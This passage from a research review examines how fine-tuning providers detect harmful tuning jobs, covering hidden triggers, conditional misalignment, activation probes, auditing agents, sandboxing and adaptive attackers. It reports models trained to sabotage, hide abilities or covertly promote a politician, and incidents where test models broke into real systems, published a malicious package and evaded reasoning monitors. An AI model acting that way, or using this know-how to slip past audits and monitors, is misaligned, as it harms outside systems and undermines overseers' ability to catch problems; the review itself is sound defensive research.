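Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar mathematics to 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests, and 30% of them were enough to reliably predict the risk from the rest.

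Both studies drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. A hidden trigger breaks that assumption, because prompts without the trigger don't reveal the behaviour it produces. Qi and colleagues' GPT-3.5 Turbo model with a hidden trigger gave about 14 worst-grade answers to the 330 plain requests, compared with 6 before tuning. The z-score for that increase is 1.8, so a provider that blocks models above 2.5 would release this one.

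Conditional behaviour can also arise without anyone planting it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked the models eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, such as how to make money quickly. They asked each question both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as Python text, which resembled the training data.

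| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

*From Dubiński and colleagues.*

A provider using the plain questions would have had almost no warning, even when 90% of the file was insecure code. In the Python layout, even models trained on 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers.

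The condition that triggers misaligned answers can be a topic as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness hadn't fallen, so a general quality check would not have revealed the problem either.

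A model retrained on harmless data can pass for the same reason. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models then behaved well on plain questions but still gave misaligned answers in the Python layout. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred benign samples reverse emergent misalignment, but they measured the recovery with generic questions, which may miss this kind of failure. A customer whose model fails the provider's test could add harmless data, pass on the second attempt and still have a model that misbehaves on the customer's own kind of task.

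GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code that researchers had presented as material for a security course, when the prompt contained cues from that training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. This data had also seemed to do little damage before. A provider can write prompts that resemble the customer's file, but it has to read the data to do so, which means it is no longer testing the model in isolation.

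### Checks on the model's activations

A provider can also examine what happens inside the tuned model while it processes a prompt. In principle, this can reveal a change before it affects the answers.

Wang and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They recorded the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after tuning and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. To find out which ones mattered, they strengthened the top-ranked features in the original model and weakened them in misaligned models. One feature had an especially strong effect both when strengthened and when weakened. In ordinary text it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

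They then trained models on different mixtures of good and bad data. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was insecure code or wrong health advice, while the models still scored 0% on the behavioural test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The early rise may reflect a real problem that plain questions don't bring out, rather than a false alarm, because Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misbehaviour in models trained on 5% insecure code.

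The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned models that Wang and colleagues examined. They warn that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and compared models before and after a short period of training. When they measured activity on the training data alone, the feature was still among the 100 whose activity had risen most, but someone would have to inspect all 100 to recognise it.

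A probe also has to be applied at the right point. Cao and colleagues' tuned models still detected harm at the end of a harmful request, so a probe applied only there would find nothing wrong with one Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of such requests.

Cao and colleagues measured the gap between the probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of scores within each group. They took this measurement at the last position before the answer begins, where the distinction weakened. The table shows how much of the starting model's gap remained after tuning.

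| Starting model | Gap remaining where refusals weakened | Gap remaining where they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27–34% | 89–102% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33–37% | 42–94% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 20–45% | 46–93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57–76% | 88–99% |

*Models tuned with LoRA, from Cao and colleagues.*

For each starting model, every tuned model with weakened refusals had a smaller gap than every one without. But no single cut-off works for all starting models, so a provider would have to set one for each. A cut-off of 60%, for example, would flag some Gemma models that still refused and miss some Qwen models with weakened refusals.

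The gap also shrank early in training. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, it had fallen to a median of 50% after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 45%. By then, harmful compliance had risen less than half as far as it eventually would. A provider could therefore check a job partway through and stop it before paying for the rest. But the provider can run the probe only on requests it supplies, so the probe would probably miss a trigger for the same reason a behavioural test would.

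Probes can catch some harm that data screens miss. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on single false facts and used a truthfulness probe to measure how strongly each tuned model still represented the true version. Across 12 facts, models that represented the true version more strongly gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and persona vectors couldn't distinguish the more damaging framing from the less damaging one. But to use this probe, a provider has to know which facts the dataset changes and write true and false statements about each one. Twelve facts are also a small sample, and the one about Pluto didn't fit the pattern.

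### Comparing the tuned model with its starting model

Some unwanted behaviour has nothing to do with refusals. A tuned model might insert the same name or slogan whenever it performs one kind of task, for example because someone slipped promotional rows into a company's data. Each answer would look harmless, so a judge of harmful content would pass it. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for this by comparing the tuned model with its starting model:

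1. Give both models the same prompts from 141 kinds of task, followed by the same continuation, which the starting model writes.
2. At each position in the continuation, compare the two models' probabilities for the next word fragment. Average the differences for each task and shortlist the three tasks with the largest.
3. Sample 90 answers from each model on each shortlisted task.
4. Flag the tuned model if a new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers on a task and in none of the starting model's.

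The comparison in step 2 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for each possible fragment. D is zero if the models agree completely and reaches its maximum, log 2, if they have no likely fragment in common.

Sun and colleagues trained 108 Llama models, each on 1,000 ordinary rows plus 10 to 50 rows with planted content. The method flagged 56 of them and named the correct task. Most of the models it missed rarely produced the planted content. It caught 45 of the 53 models that produced the content in at least 60% of answers. It was also correct for 61 of 108 Qwen models.

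The test raised few false alarms, flagging 1 of 30 clean models and 1 or 2 of another 48, depending on the random seed used to generate the answers. Each of those 48 had trained on a different task, so they are a reasonable stand-in for the models of customers with narrow uses. Most of the false alarms among them came from one model that had learned to write "record" in almost every answer because its training task called for it. A new word that appears constantly may therefore be something the customer intended.

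This low rate depends on the shortlist. When Sun and colleagues instead searched all 141 tasks for repeated phrases, they wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. The full search also used about 31 times as much GPU time. With the shortlist, generating the tuned model's answers takes about seven minutes on one high-end GPU.

The task with the planted content also has to be on the provider's list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. Varied training data also makes detection harder, because harmless changes can push the affected task off the shortlist. On a subset of 12 models, the method named the correct task for 8 when the ordinary rows came from 20 tasks, but for at most 2 when they came from 40 or 100. A shortlist of ten tasks brought the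 number back to 8 but took 3.3 times as much work.

Access to the models' internals didn't improve the shortlist. Next-word probabilities put the affected task in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 25 for hidden states and 29 for attention outputs. Internal signals did better only when Sun and colleagues also had clean models tuned on the same task, which a provider usually won't have for a new customer.

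### Training a model to describe what it learned

A provider can easily ask a tuned model what it has learned, but the answers are often unreliable. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make them more accurate. They built several hundred tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or making errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one small LoRA adapter across these models so that each model described its own habit when the adapter was attached. Further training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. A provider can then attach the same adapter to a new tuned model and ask about unusual behaviour.

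This approach suits hosted fine-tuning, where many customers' models share one starting model and the provider has all the weights. Training the adapter takes a lot of resources but only has to be done once, and each later check needs only some questions and answers.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden unwanted behaviors and extra training not to disclose them. An auditing agent with the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The scoring was generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A provider given such a list would still have to work out which guess, if any, was correct.

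A harder test used nine models that behaved normally in plain language but complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. A provider testing these models with a generic set of harmful requests would find nothing wrong. With five guesses, the adapter method identified the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts and found it at least once in seven of the nine models. Its descriptions mentioned the compliance but never the cipher, so the provider would know that something was wrong but not which prompt would confirm it.

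The results were weaker for two models that another team had trained to hide their abilities. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. The adapter described a hidden ability in 33.0% of answers from these models, and in 15.8% of answers from similar models that weren't hiding anything. That difference could help rank models for closer inspection, but it would also produce many false alarms. The method may work better with larger models. On new models with familiar kinds of habit, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion.

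### Isolating a model that can use tools

A provider can easily isolate a tuned model that only writes text by withholding it from the customer. But a model that can run code or send messages could do damage during the test.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They occurred during exercises where Claude had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open by mistake. Models then broke into real organisations' systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

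Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so the fourth incident, from January, was not found until August. Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. New monitors that block actions in real time catch such behaviour reliably, but monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident with the Python package, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true.

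These weren't customers' models, and their instructions were to attack computers, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. But a provider that tests a tuned model also runs a model whose refusals may be gone, so the same precautions make sense. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends several more for cybersecurity tests:

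- Block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and keep access keys outside the sandbox.
- Verify the configuration before every test.
- Phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a false statement about the environment can lead the model to treat real systems as fake.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, since a model that can't finish its task often looks for a way around the limits.
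- Monitor the model's actions and network traffic during the test, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

A correctly configured sandbox can still fail to contain a model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment in July of that year. The sandbox was sealed, but the models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic now has models try to break out of its own sandboxes so it can fix the weaknesses they find.

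The safest arrangement is to connect no real tools and have another language model generate the tools' replies. Anthropic tested a deliberately misaligned model this way, and the model attacked only simulated systems. However, the tested model may detect the simulation, as some malware detects a sandbox. When Anthropic recreated the Python package incident in simulation, two newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than the original had, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these results imply for real systems.

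## Do reading and running together catch more than either alone?

A provider that has read the customer's data can write behavioural tests to match it. The most direct comparison of reading the data, running the model and doing both is Egler, Schulman and Carlini's *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). They built an auditing agent, a language model that uses tools to investigate a fine-tuning job and gives the job a risk score. They varied the agent's tools to measure what each kind of evidence contributed.

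### Thirteen jobs and one auditor

Egler and colleagues trained 13 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight of the jobs were harmful:

- two tied compliance with harmful requests to particular standing instructions;
- two hid harmful content in an encoding;
- one mixed a few planted rows, 1% of the total, into an ordinary file;
- one taught insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment;
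- one taught insecure code only in the presence of a trigger;
- one used subliminal learning, with number sequences from a misaligned teacher.

The five harmless jobs used Alpaca, HelpSteer (a similar collection of helpful answers), a dataset linking protein sequences to diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material.

All eight harmful jobs passed OpenAI's own checks, and OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged no rows in most of the harmful datasets. It flagged the most rows in the two datasets that Egler and colleagues built from HelpSteer, but it also flags 10.75% of the rows in HelpSteer itself, and none of the rows it flagged in the mixed file were the planted ones. A screen that counted flagged rows would have rejected the benign HelpSteer file before most of the harmful ones.

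The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training for the task. Egler and colleagues gave it different combinations of six tools:

- **Dataset:** view the training rows, one at a time.
- **Summaries:** have a cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the whole file in blocks of 100 rows and copy out anything suspicious.
- **Queries:** send the same prompt to the starting model and the tuned model and compare the answers.
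- **Fixed benchmark:** run HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' set of harmful requests.
- **Tailored benchmark:** run the same requests with changes, such as standing instructions copied from the training data, or an encoding.
- **Python:** write and run code, mostly to encode prompts and decode answers.

The auditor used the tools in any order and, when ready, scored the job from 0 (no risk) to 10 (high risk). Egler and colleagues audited every job 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. A provider would choose a cut-off and hold back any job that scored at or above it.

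### What each set of tools caught

The table gives the detection rate at three false-alarm rates, and the AUROC.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Fixed benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, queries, fixed benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
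| Dataset, queries, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, queries, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Dataset, queries, tailored benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| Dataset, queries, tailored benchmark, summaries, Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

*From Egler and colleagues.*

The largest set had five tools, with the tailored benchmark in place of the fixed one. With that set, the auditor could both read the data and run the models, and it caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. That was more than twice what it caught with only the dataset (23.1%) or only the fixed benchmark (19.4%). When it could only question the models, it did little better than guessing.

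The combination does less well on AUROC. The dataset alone scored 0.849, better than the five tools together (0.811) and only slightly worse than the best set of tools (0.865). Extra tools raised the scores of most harmful jobs, but also of some harmless ones. Harmful jobs with strong evidence against them moved to the top of the scale, where a strict cut-off could catch them, but harmful and harmless jobs in the middle became harder to tell apart. The top of the scale matters more to a provider that can tolerate few false alarms.

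The auditor caught slightly less when it could read the dataset and send the model free-form queries than when it had the dataset alone. It caught more when it could run hundreds of harmful requests under conditions it had found in the data, or when it had summaries of the entire file.

### How the data guides the test

In a successful audit, the auditor forms a hypothesis by reading the data and tests it by running the tuned model. For example, one fine-tuning job trained a model to comply with harmful requests when it was given particular standing instructions. The auditor noticed the unusual instructions in the training rows and suspected that they would switch off the model's refusals. It then ran the benchmark three times. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of requests under the suspicious instructions and 10% under ordinary ones, which shows that the behaviour depended on the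 instructions. The starting model gave no harmful answers under the suspicious instructions, which shows that the fine-tuning caused the behaviour.

Egler and colleagues published one report for each job, and the figures in them show how much the prompts based on the data added:

| Job | Harmful answers, ordinary prompts | Harmful answers, prompts based on the data | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
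| Standing instructions, first job | 10% | 84% | 9 |
| Standing instructions, second job | 0.7% | 31.3% | 9 |
| Encoding, first job | – | 48.7% | 9 |
| Encoding, second job | 14.3% | 34.7% | 9 |
| 1% planted rows | 2.3% | 51.0% | 9 |
| Insecure code with a trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% | 9 |
| Insecure code | 11% | – | 8 |
| Subliminal learning | 4.3% | – | 6 |
| *Harmless:* protein data | 7.3% | – | 6 |
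| *Harmless:* insecure code for teaching | 1.7% | – | 6 |
| *Harmless:* Kashmiri | 7% | – | 4 |
| *Harmless:* HelpSteer | 2.3% | – | 3 |
| *Harmless:* Alpaca | 7.3% | – | 2 |

*One audit per job, from reports published by Egler and colleagues. A dash means that the report gives no figure.*

On ordinary prompts, the model trained on Alpaca gave more harmful answers than the model with a trigger and three times as many as the model with planted rows, so no cut-off based on the number of harmful answers to these prompts would separate the harmful jobs from the harmless ones. Prompts based on the fine-tuning data produced harmful answers at least 31% of the time in every case where the auditor reported a figure.

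Reading also has to cover enough of the file. If 1% of the rows are planted, an auditor that views 20 random rows has only an 18% chance of seeing a planted one. The summaries solved this problem because Claude 3 Haiku read every row and copied out the suspicious ones for the auditor to use as test prompts.

The auditor could also work out both encodings from a few examples and write its own test requests in them. Egler and colleagues describe this as an improvement over 2024 models. The less regular encoding was harder to detect because the auditor had to track word order over a long passage.

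Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate. Its training rows were only number sequences, which gave almost no hint of what to test. In the published report, the tuned model gave slightly fewer harmful answers on the benchmark than its starting model (4.3% against 5.3%). The auditor still gave it a 6, partly because it continued lists of harmful words, but noted that the starting model did this too. Two harmless jobs also received a 6, so a cut-off low enough to flag this model would have flagged them too. Egler and colleagues consider this class less likely in practice, since the submitter may need access to a misaligned teacher built on the same starting model.

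Some of the other classes may have been unusually easy to recognise. The job with a trigger received some of the highest average scores, and Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included descriptions of such models. All eight classes came from published research, so a class that nobody has written about could be harder to detect.

A provider could apply the main idea without an agent by extracting the standing instructions from a customer's file, including the rare ones, and running its usual refusal test under each. This would cover the jobs whose harmful behaviour depends on standing instructions, but it would miss encodings and most triggers. Egler and colleagues didn't test this version separately, so it's unknown how much of the 56.2% it would achieve.

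### How firm is the 56.2%?

With 100 harmless audits, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. The 56.2% detection rate came from a cut-off score of 9, which flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits and 1 of the 100 harmless ones. To eliminate that false alarm, a provider would have to raise the cut-off to 10, which only 10 harmful audits reached, so the detection rate would fall to 6.2%. If the one harmless audit had scored 8 instead of 9, the detection rate with no false alarms would also have been 56.2%.

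The same fragility explains why the auditor, when it had the tailored benchmark and summaries but not Python, caught 4.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate and 59.5% at 5%. High scores on two or three harmless jobs are enough to cause such a gap. At the 5% rate, the auditor caught between 51% and 60% of harmful jobs with each of the five largest sets of tools, so those figures are probably a better guide to what reading and running can do together.

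One false alarm in 100 audits is also a poor estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to 5.4% if the audits were independent, but they covered only five datasets, 20 times each. Even if the auditor reliably clears all five, it could still reliably flag up to 45% of honest datasets, because five random datasets would all fall outside that 45% about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). None of the five closely resembles the support conversations, legal documents, fiction and moderation examples that real customers submit.

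Egler and colleagues also chose the best of nine tool sets using the same audits they report. The gap between 56.2% for the five tools and 47.7% for the smaller set with the tailored benchmark is about 14 audits out of 160, which could easily be chance. The gap between 56.2% and 23.1% for the dataset alone is much larger, and at 5% false alarms the combination still leads by 60.1% to 43.1%. It is reasonable to conclude that the combination helps, but not that these five tools are the best set.

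The detection rate also depends on the mix of harmful jobs. The eight classes are equally represented, which is unlikely in real submissions. Egler and colleagues included only jobs that moderation misses, so the 56.2% is the detection rate for harmful jobs that have already passed moderation. A pipeline that also screened out openly harmful files would catch a larger share of all harmful jobs.

### Ten audits and a reviewer

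A single auditor can fix on one suspicion and neglect the rest of the file, so Egler and colleagues tried a panel. Ten auditors investigated the same job separately. An eleventh read their conclusions, could check their full transcripts, ran its own tests and gave the final score. All of them had only the dataset and free-form queries.

| Auditors | No false alarms | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
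| One | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Ten and a reviewer | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

*From Egler and colleagues.*

The panel did better with two tools than most single auditors did with more. It also caught 49.4% with no false alarms, so its result depends less on one unlucky score. But it takes at least ten times the work, although a single audit costs little compared with the training job.

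If each auditor independently had a 20% chance of finding decisive evidence, at least one auditor on a panel of ten would find it 89% of the time. The panel caught only about half of the harmful jobs, which suggests that nearly all auditors would miss certain jobs. Adding more auditors of the same kind wouldn't catch those jobs.

An earlier experiment showed a similar benefit. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), agents tried to identify a model's hidden goal. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42% of the time. A tool for searching the training data was among the most important, along with tools for inspecting the model's internals. However, the agents knew that the model had a hidden goal, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms.

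A panel can also lose evidence when it combines results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on five tuned versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it. For each model, an automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, a summary report and average scores. A researcher who didn't know which models were which used this material to classify all five correctly within two hours.

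The automated auditor's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but the auditor left it out of the overall report, and averaging hid it among many examples of generally erratic behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A provider that pools audits should therefore look at the worst findings as well as the average.

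The harmless models in this test were more erratic than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells. If they had behaved as well as that version, average scores alone would have revealed all three saboteurs. Customers' harmless models often have somewhat weaker safety than their starting model, so a hosting provider is likely to face the harder case, in which average scores alone don't reveal every saboteur.

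### Other auditors, and attempts to distract them

Egler and colleagues repeated the audits with two other models, again using only the dataset and queries. OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate, close to the 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B gave harmless jobs low scores but couldn't get the harmful models to reveal their behaviour. Claude was better than both at writing test prompts that matched patterns in the data, though it gave harmless jobs higher scores.

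All three auditors are old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with a model from 2026. A newer auditor would probably understand more encodings and write better tests. It might also raise more false alarms, because a skilled auditor can get a harmful answer out of a harmless model. In one audit, Claude sent a harmful request in scrambled text to the tuned Alpaca model, which answered it, while the starting model recognised the request and refused.

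More capable models may also have safeguards that interfere with auditing. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the stronger Opus 4 because Opus refused to engage with explicit encodings or with chemical, biological and nuclear topics. A provider that audits with its own model could presumably lift these restrictions for audits.

The auditor reads text that the submitter wrote, so a submitter could try to mislead it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor through the training data, and none of their attempts succeeded. They don't say how many attempts they made, and they expect a more sophisticated submitter might do better.

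### When is a flag on honest data an error?

Egler and colleagues labelled each job as harmful or harmless according to its purpose. But they instructed the auditor to judge the tuned model's safety by whether it refuses harmful requests, how useful its harmful answers are, and how widely the problem extends. A job with a harmless purpose that damages the model's safety should get a high score under those instructions, but the experiment counts that score as a false alarm.

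The protein job is the clearest example. Its data was legitimate, and the tuned model still refused most harmful requests. But when the auditor asked about weaponising biological material in the format of the training data, the tuned model gave an analysis that the starting model had refused to give. A provider that wants to avoid releasing unsafe models should at least hold this one for closer review. The auditor also flagged the model's short, confident answers about disease as possible medical misinformation. That objection is easier to dismiss as an error, because giving such answers was the customer's task.

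The case against the Kashmiri model is weaker. It stopped refusing some harmful requests in Kashmiri, but its replies were mostly gibberish, and it still refused in English. The auditor scored it 4, which seems reasonable for a real but minor weakness.

The teaching material is harder to classify. Egler and colleagues counted it as harmless because such data had not appeared to cause emergent misalignment, although Dubiński and colleagues later found exceptions with GPT-4.1. The audited model, a version of GPT-4o, may or may not have shared that problem, but the auditor found that it wrote insecure code in response to ordinary requests without warning the user. That code could harm a developer who used it, whatever the customer intended.

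Egler and colleagues accept part of this argument. They want to avoid disrupting legitimate customers, but they make an exception for customers who unintentionally make a model harmful. By that standard, the false-alarm rate is lower than reported. A provider could avoid the confusion by giving separate verdicts on whether the model is safe to release and whether the customer appears to have acted in bad faith. An unsafe model could be retrained on better data, and only apparent bad faith would justify investigating the account.

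### When the test fails to confirm a suspicion

When the data and the test results disagree, they don't carry equal weight as evidence. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to covertly promote one politician's interests when a conversation met certain conditions. Five standard ways of questioning the models never revealed this unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even then, each method succeeded at most 17% of the time.

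Reading the data gave more warning. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of three training files, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Share of harmful rows in the file | Rows rated 5 | Of those, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

*From Lamerton and Roger.*

They argue that one flagged row is enough to start an investigation. But in each sample, two ordinary rows also received the top rating, so a clean file of similar conversations would probably trigger an investigation too. The provider would then need a behavioural test to tell the two kinds of file apart.

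That test would usually have missed the harmful behaviour in these models. They showed it in 56% to 65% of new conversations that followed the pattern of the training data, but in only 3 of 60 audits where an automated auditor knew both the politician and the conditions and wrote its own conversations. A provider should therefore base its test prompts closely on the suspicious rows, and it shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that the rows are harmless. It also needs to keep the data until the tests are finished, as Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests for training data in general.

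Which tools work best may also depend on how the model acquired its behaviour. Anthropic used two methods to instil hidden behaviours in the AuditBench models, and two more to train them not to confess. According to *AuditBench* (2026), results from models trained on synthetic documents often didn't carry over to models trained on example conversations. The ranking of tools in Egler and colleagues' experiment could likewise change with a different set of harmful fine-tuning jobs.

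### Adding the model's internals

The auditor in Egler and colleagues' experiment saw only text, and they suggest also giving it access to the tuned model's internals. Probes could help detect encoded content. A project summary from MATS, an AI safety research programme, reports that probes on tuned models' activations detected such content with over 99% accuracy, including in families of encodings absent from the probes' training data. Egler and colleagues' auditor had to decipher an encoding before it could test it, but a probe may not need to.

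A provider can also examine how training changed the weights. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares a job's weight changes with those from reference jobs whose nature is known. When harmful examples made up 5% of the training objective, the method distinguished harmful jobs from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It did about as well (0.998) when the harmless jobs used the same harmful requests but taught the model to refuse them, a distinction that data screens struggle to make.

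These scores aren't comparable with the auditing agent's 0.811. The main tests used well-known collections of harmful questions and answers, and a data screen could probably catch many such files. Egler and colleagues instead chose jobs that moderation misses.

A language model can review weight changes too. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read one-page summaries of how fine-tuning had changed a model. It missed seven of the harmful updates and wrongly flagged 12 clean ones. Most summaries of the missed updates contained a little evidence, and in five of the seven updates only 4% of the training data was harmful. An auditing agent that also had the training file could follow up such evidence by searching for the rows responsible, but that combination remains untested.

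## How well do the checks hold when submitters adapt?

Published detection rates for fine-tuning checks come from fixed sets of harmful jobs. An adaptive submitter can see that a job has failed, change it and try again, and will tend to end up with the kind of job the checks catch least often.

Suppose a screen catches 95% of the jobs in each of three harmful categories and 20% in a fourth. Its detection rate is 76% on a test with equal numbers from each category, but only 20% against a submitter who has found the fourth. The auditing agent's results were also uneven, as it caught every kind of job at least some of the time but caught subliminal learning least often. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers "can still frequently evade the detector".

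### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

Nobody seems to have measured how well a fine-tuning screen holds up against submitters who adapt over many attempts. Egler and colleagues came closest when they tried and failed to distract their own auditor. Better measurements exist for attacks that use only prompts.

One such attack is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model will read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences against a benchmark's fixed attacks and against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text after seeing each outcome. The defences that did best against the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones.

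*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a similar weakness for harmful requests. An automated attacker that learned from its failures succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended model and 97.9% of the time when Llama Guard 3 screened the conversation. A defence that looked up relevant safety rules lowered the success rate only to 93.4%. The paper attributes this to the attacker learning from every failed attempt while the defence stays fixed.

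Fine-tuning gives an attacker fewer chances to learn than prompting does, because trying a new prompt takes seconds, while tuning a model takes minutes or hours and leaves a record under an account. A fine-tuning screen would therefore probably fail more slowly than the figures for prompts suggest.

A check can also do badly on unfamiliar cases when nobody is trying to defeat it. BEAT detects prompts that contain a trigger, and its developers reported that it caught all of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues tried it on 11 other models with planted behaviour. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 0% to 2% of the triggers, even on a model where its AUROC was 92.6%. These models were small, and BEAT looks for changes in refusals, which some of the planted behaviours didn't affect. But a provider that relied on the original result would have had almost no protection.

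A fair test of a screen needs at least the following:

- harmful jobs of kinds that nobody used to build or adjust the screen;
- testers who see the same verdicts as a customer and can resubmit;
- confirmation that each harmful job really produces a harmful model;
- honest jobs that resemble real customers' work, so that the test can report detection at a fixed false-alarm rate;
- results for the worst kind of job as well as the average.

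*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) presents a benchmark with most of these features. The paper concerns fine-tuning jobs that hide harmful content in an encoding. The researchers reserved some encodings, and whole families of encodings, for the final test. They dropped two kinds of job because the tuned models couldn't produce harmful answers. The benchmark also includes six benign jobs, plus 57 small ones that each cover a different exam subject, and the researchers sent the benign models both harmful and ordinary requests. The benchmark doesn't include testers who adapt to the verdicts.

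The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state in advance what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. It also recommends that they have third parties gather or review the evidence, and that they repeat the assessment regularly because new attacks appear. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that a red team play the attacker and try to get around the safeguards, while the developer plots how many harmful requests each member fulfils against the time spent. This is more useful than a single detection rate. A fine-tuning provider could similarly report how many jobs and days a red team needs to get one harmful model released.

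Customers and regulators can't yet compare providers on such a measure. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or how they compare.

### When no single row is suspicious

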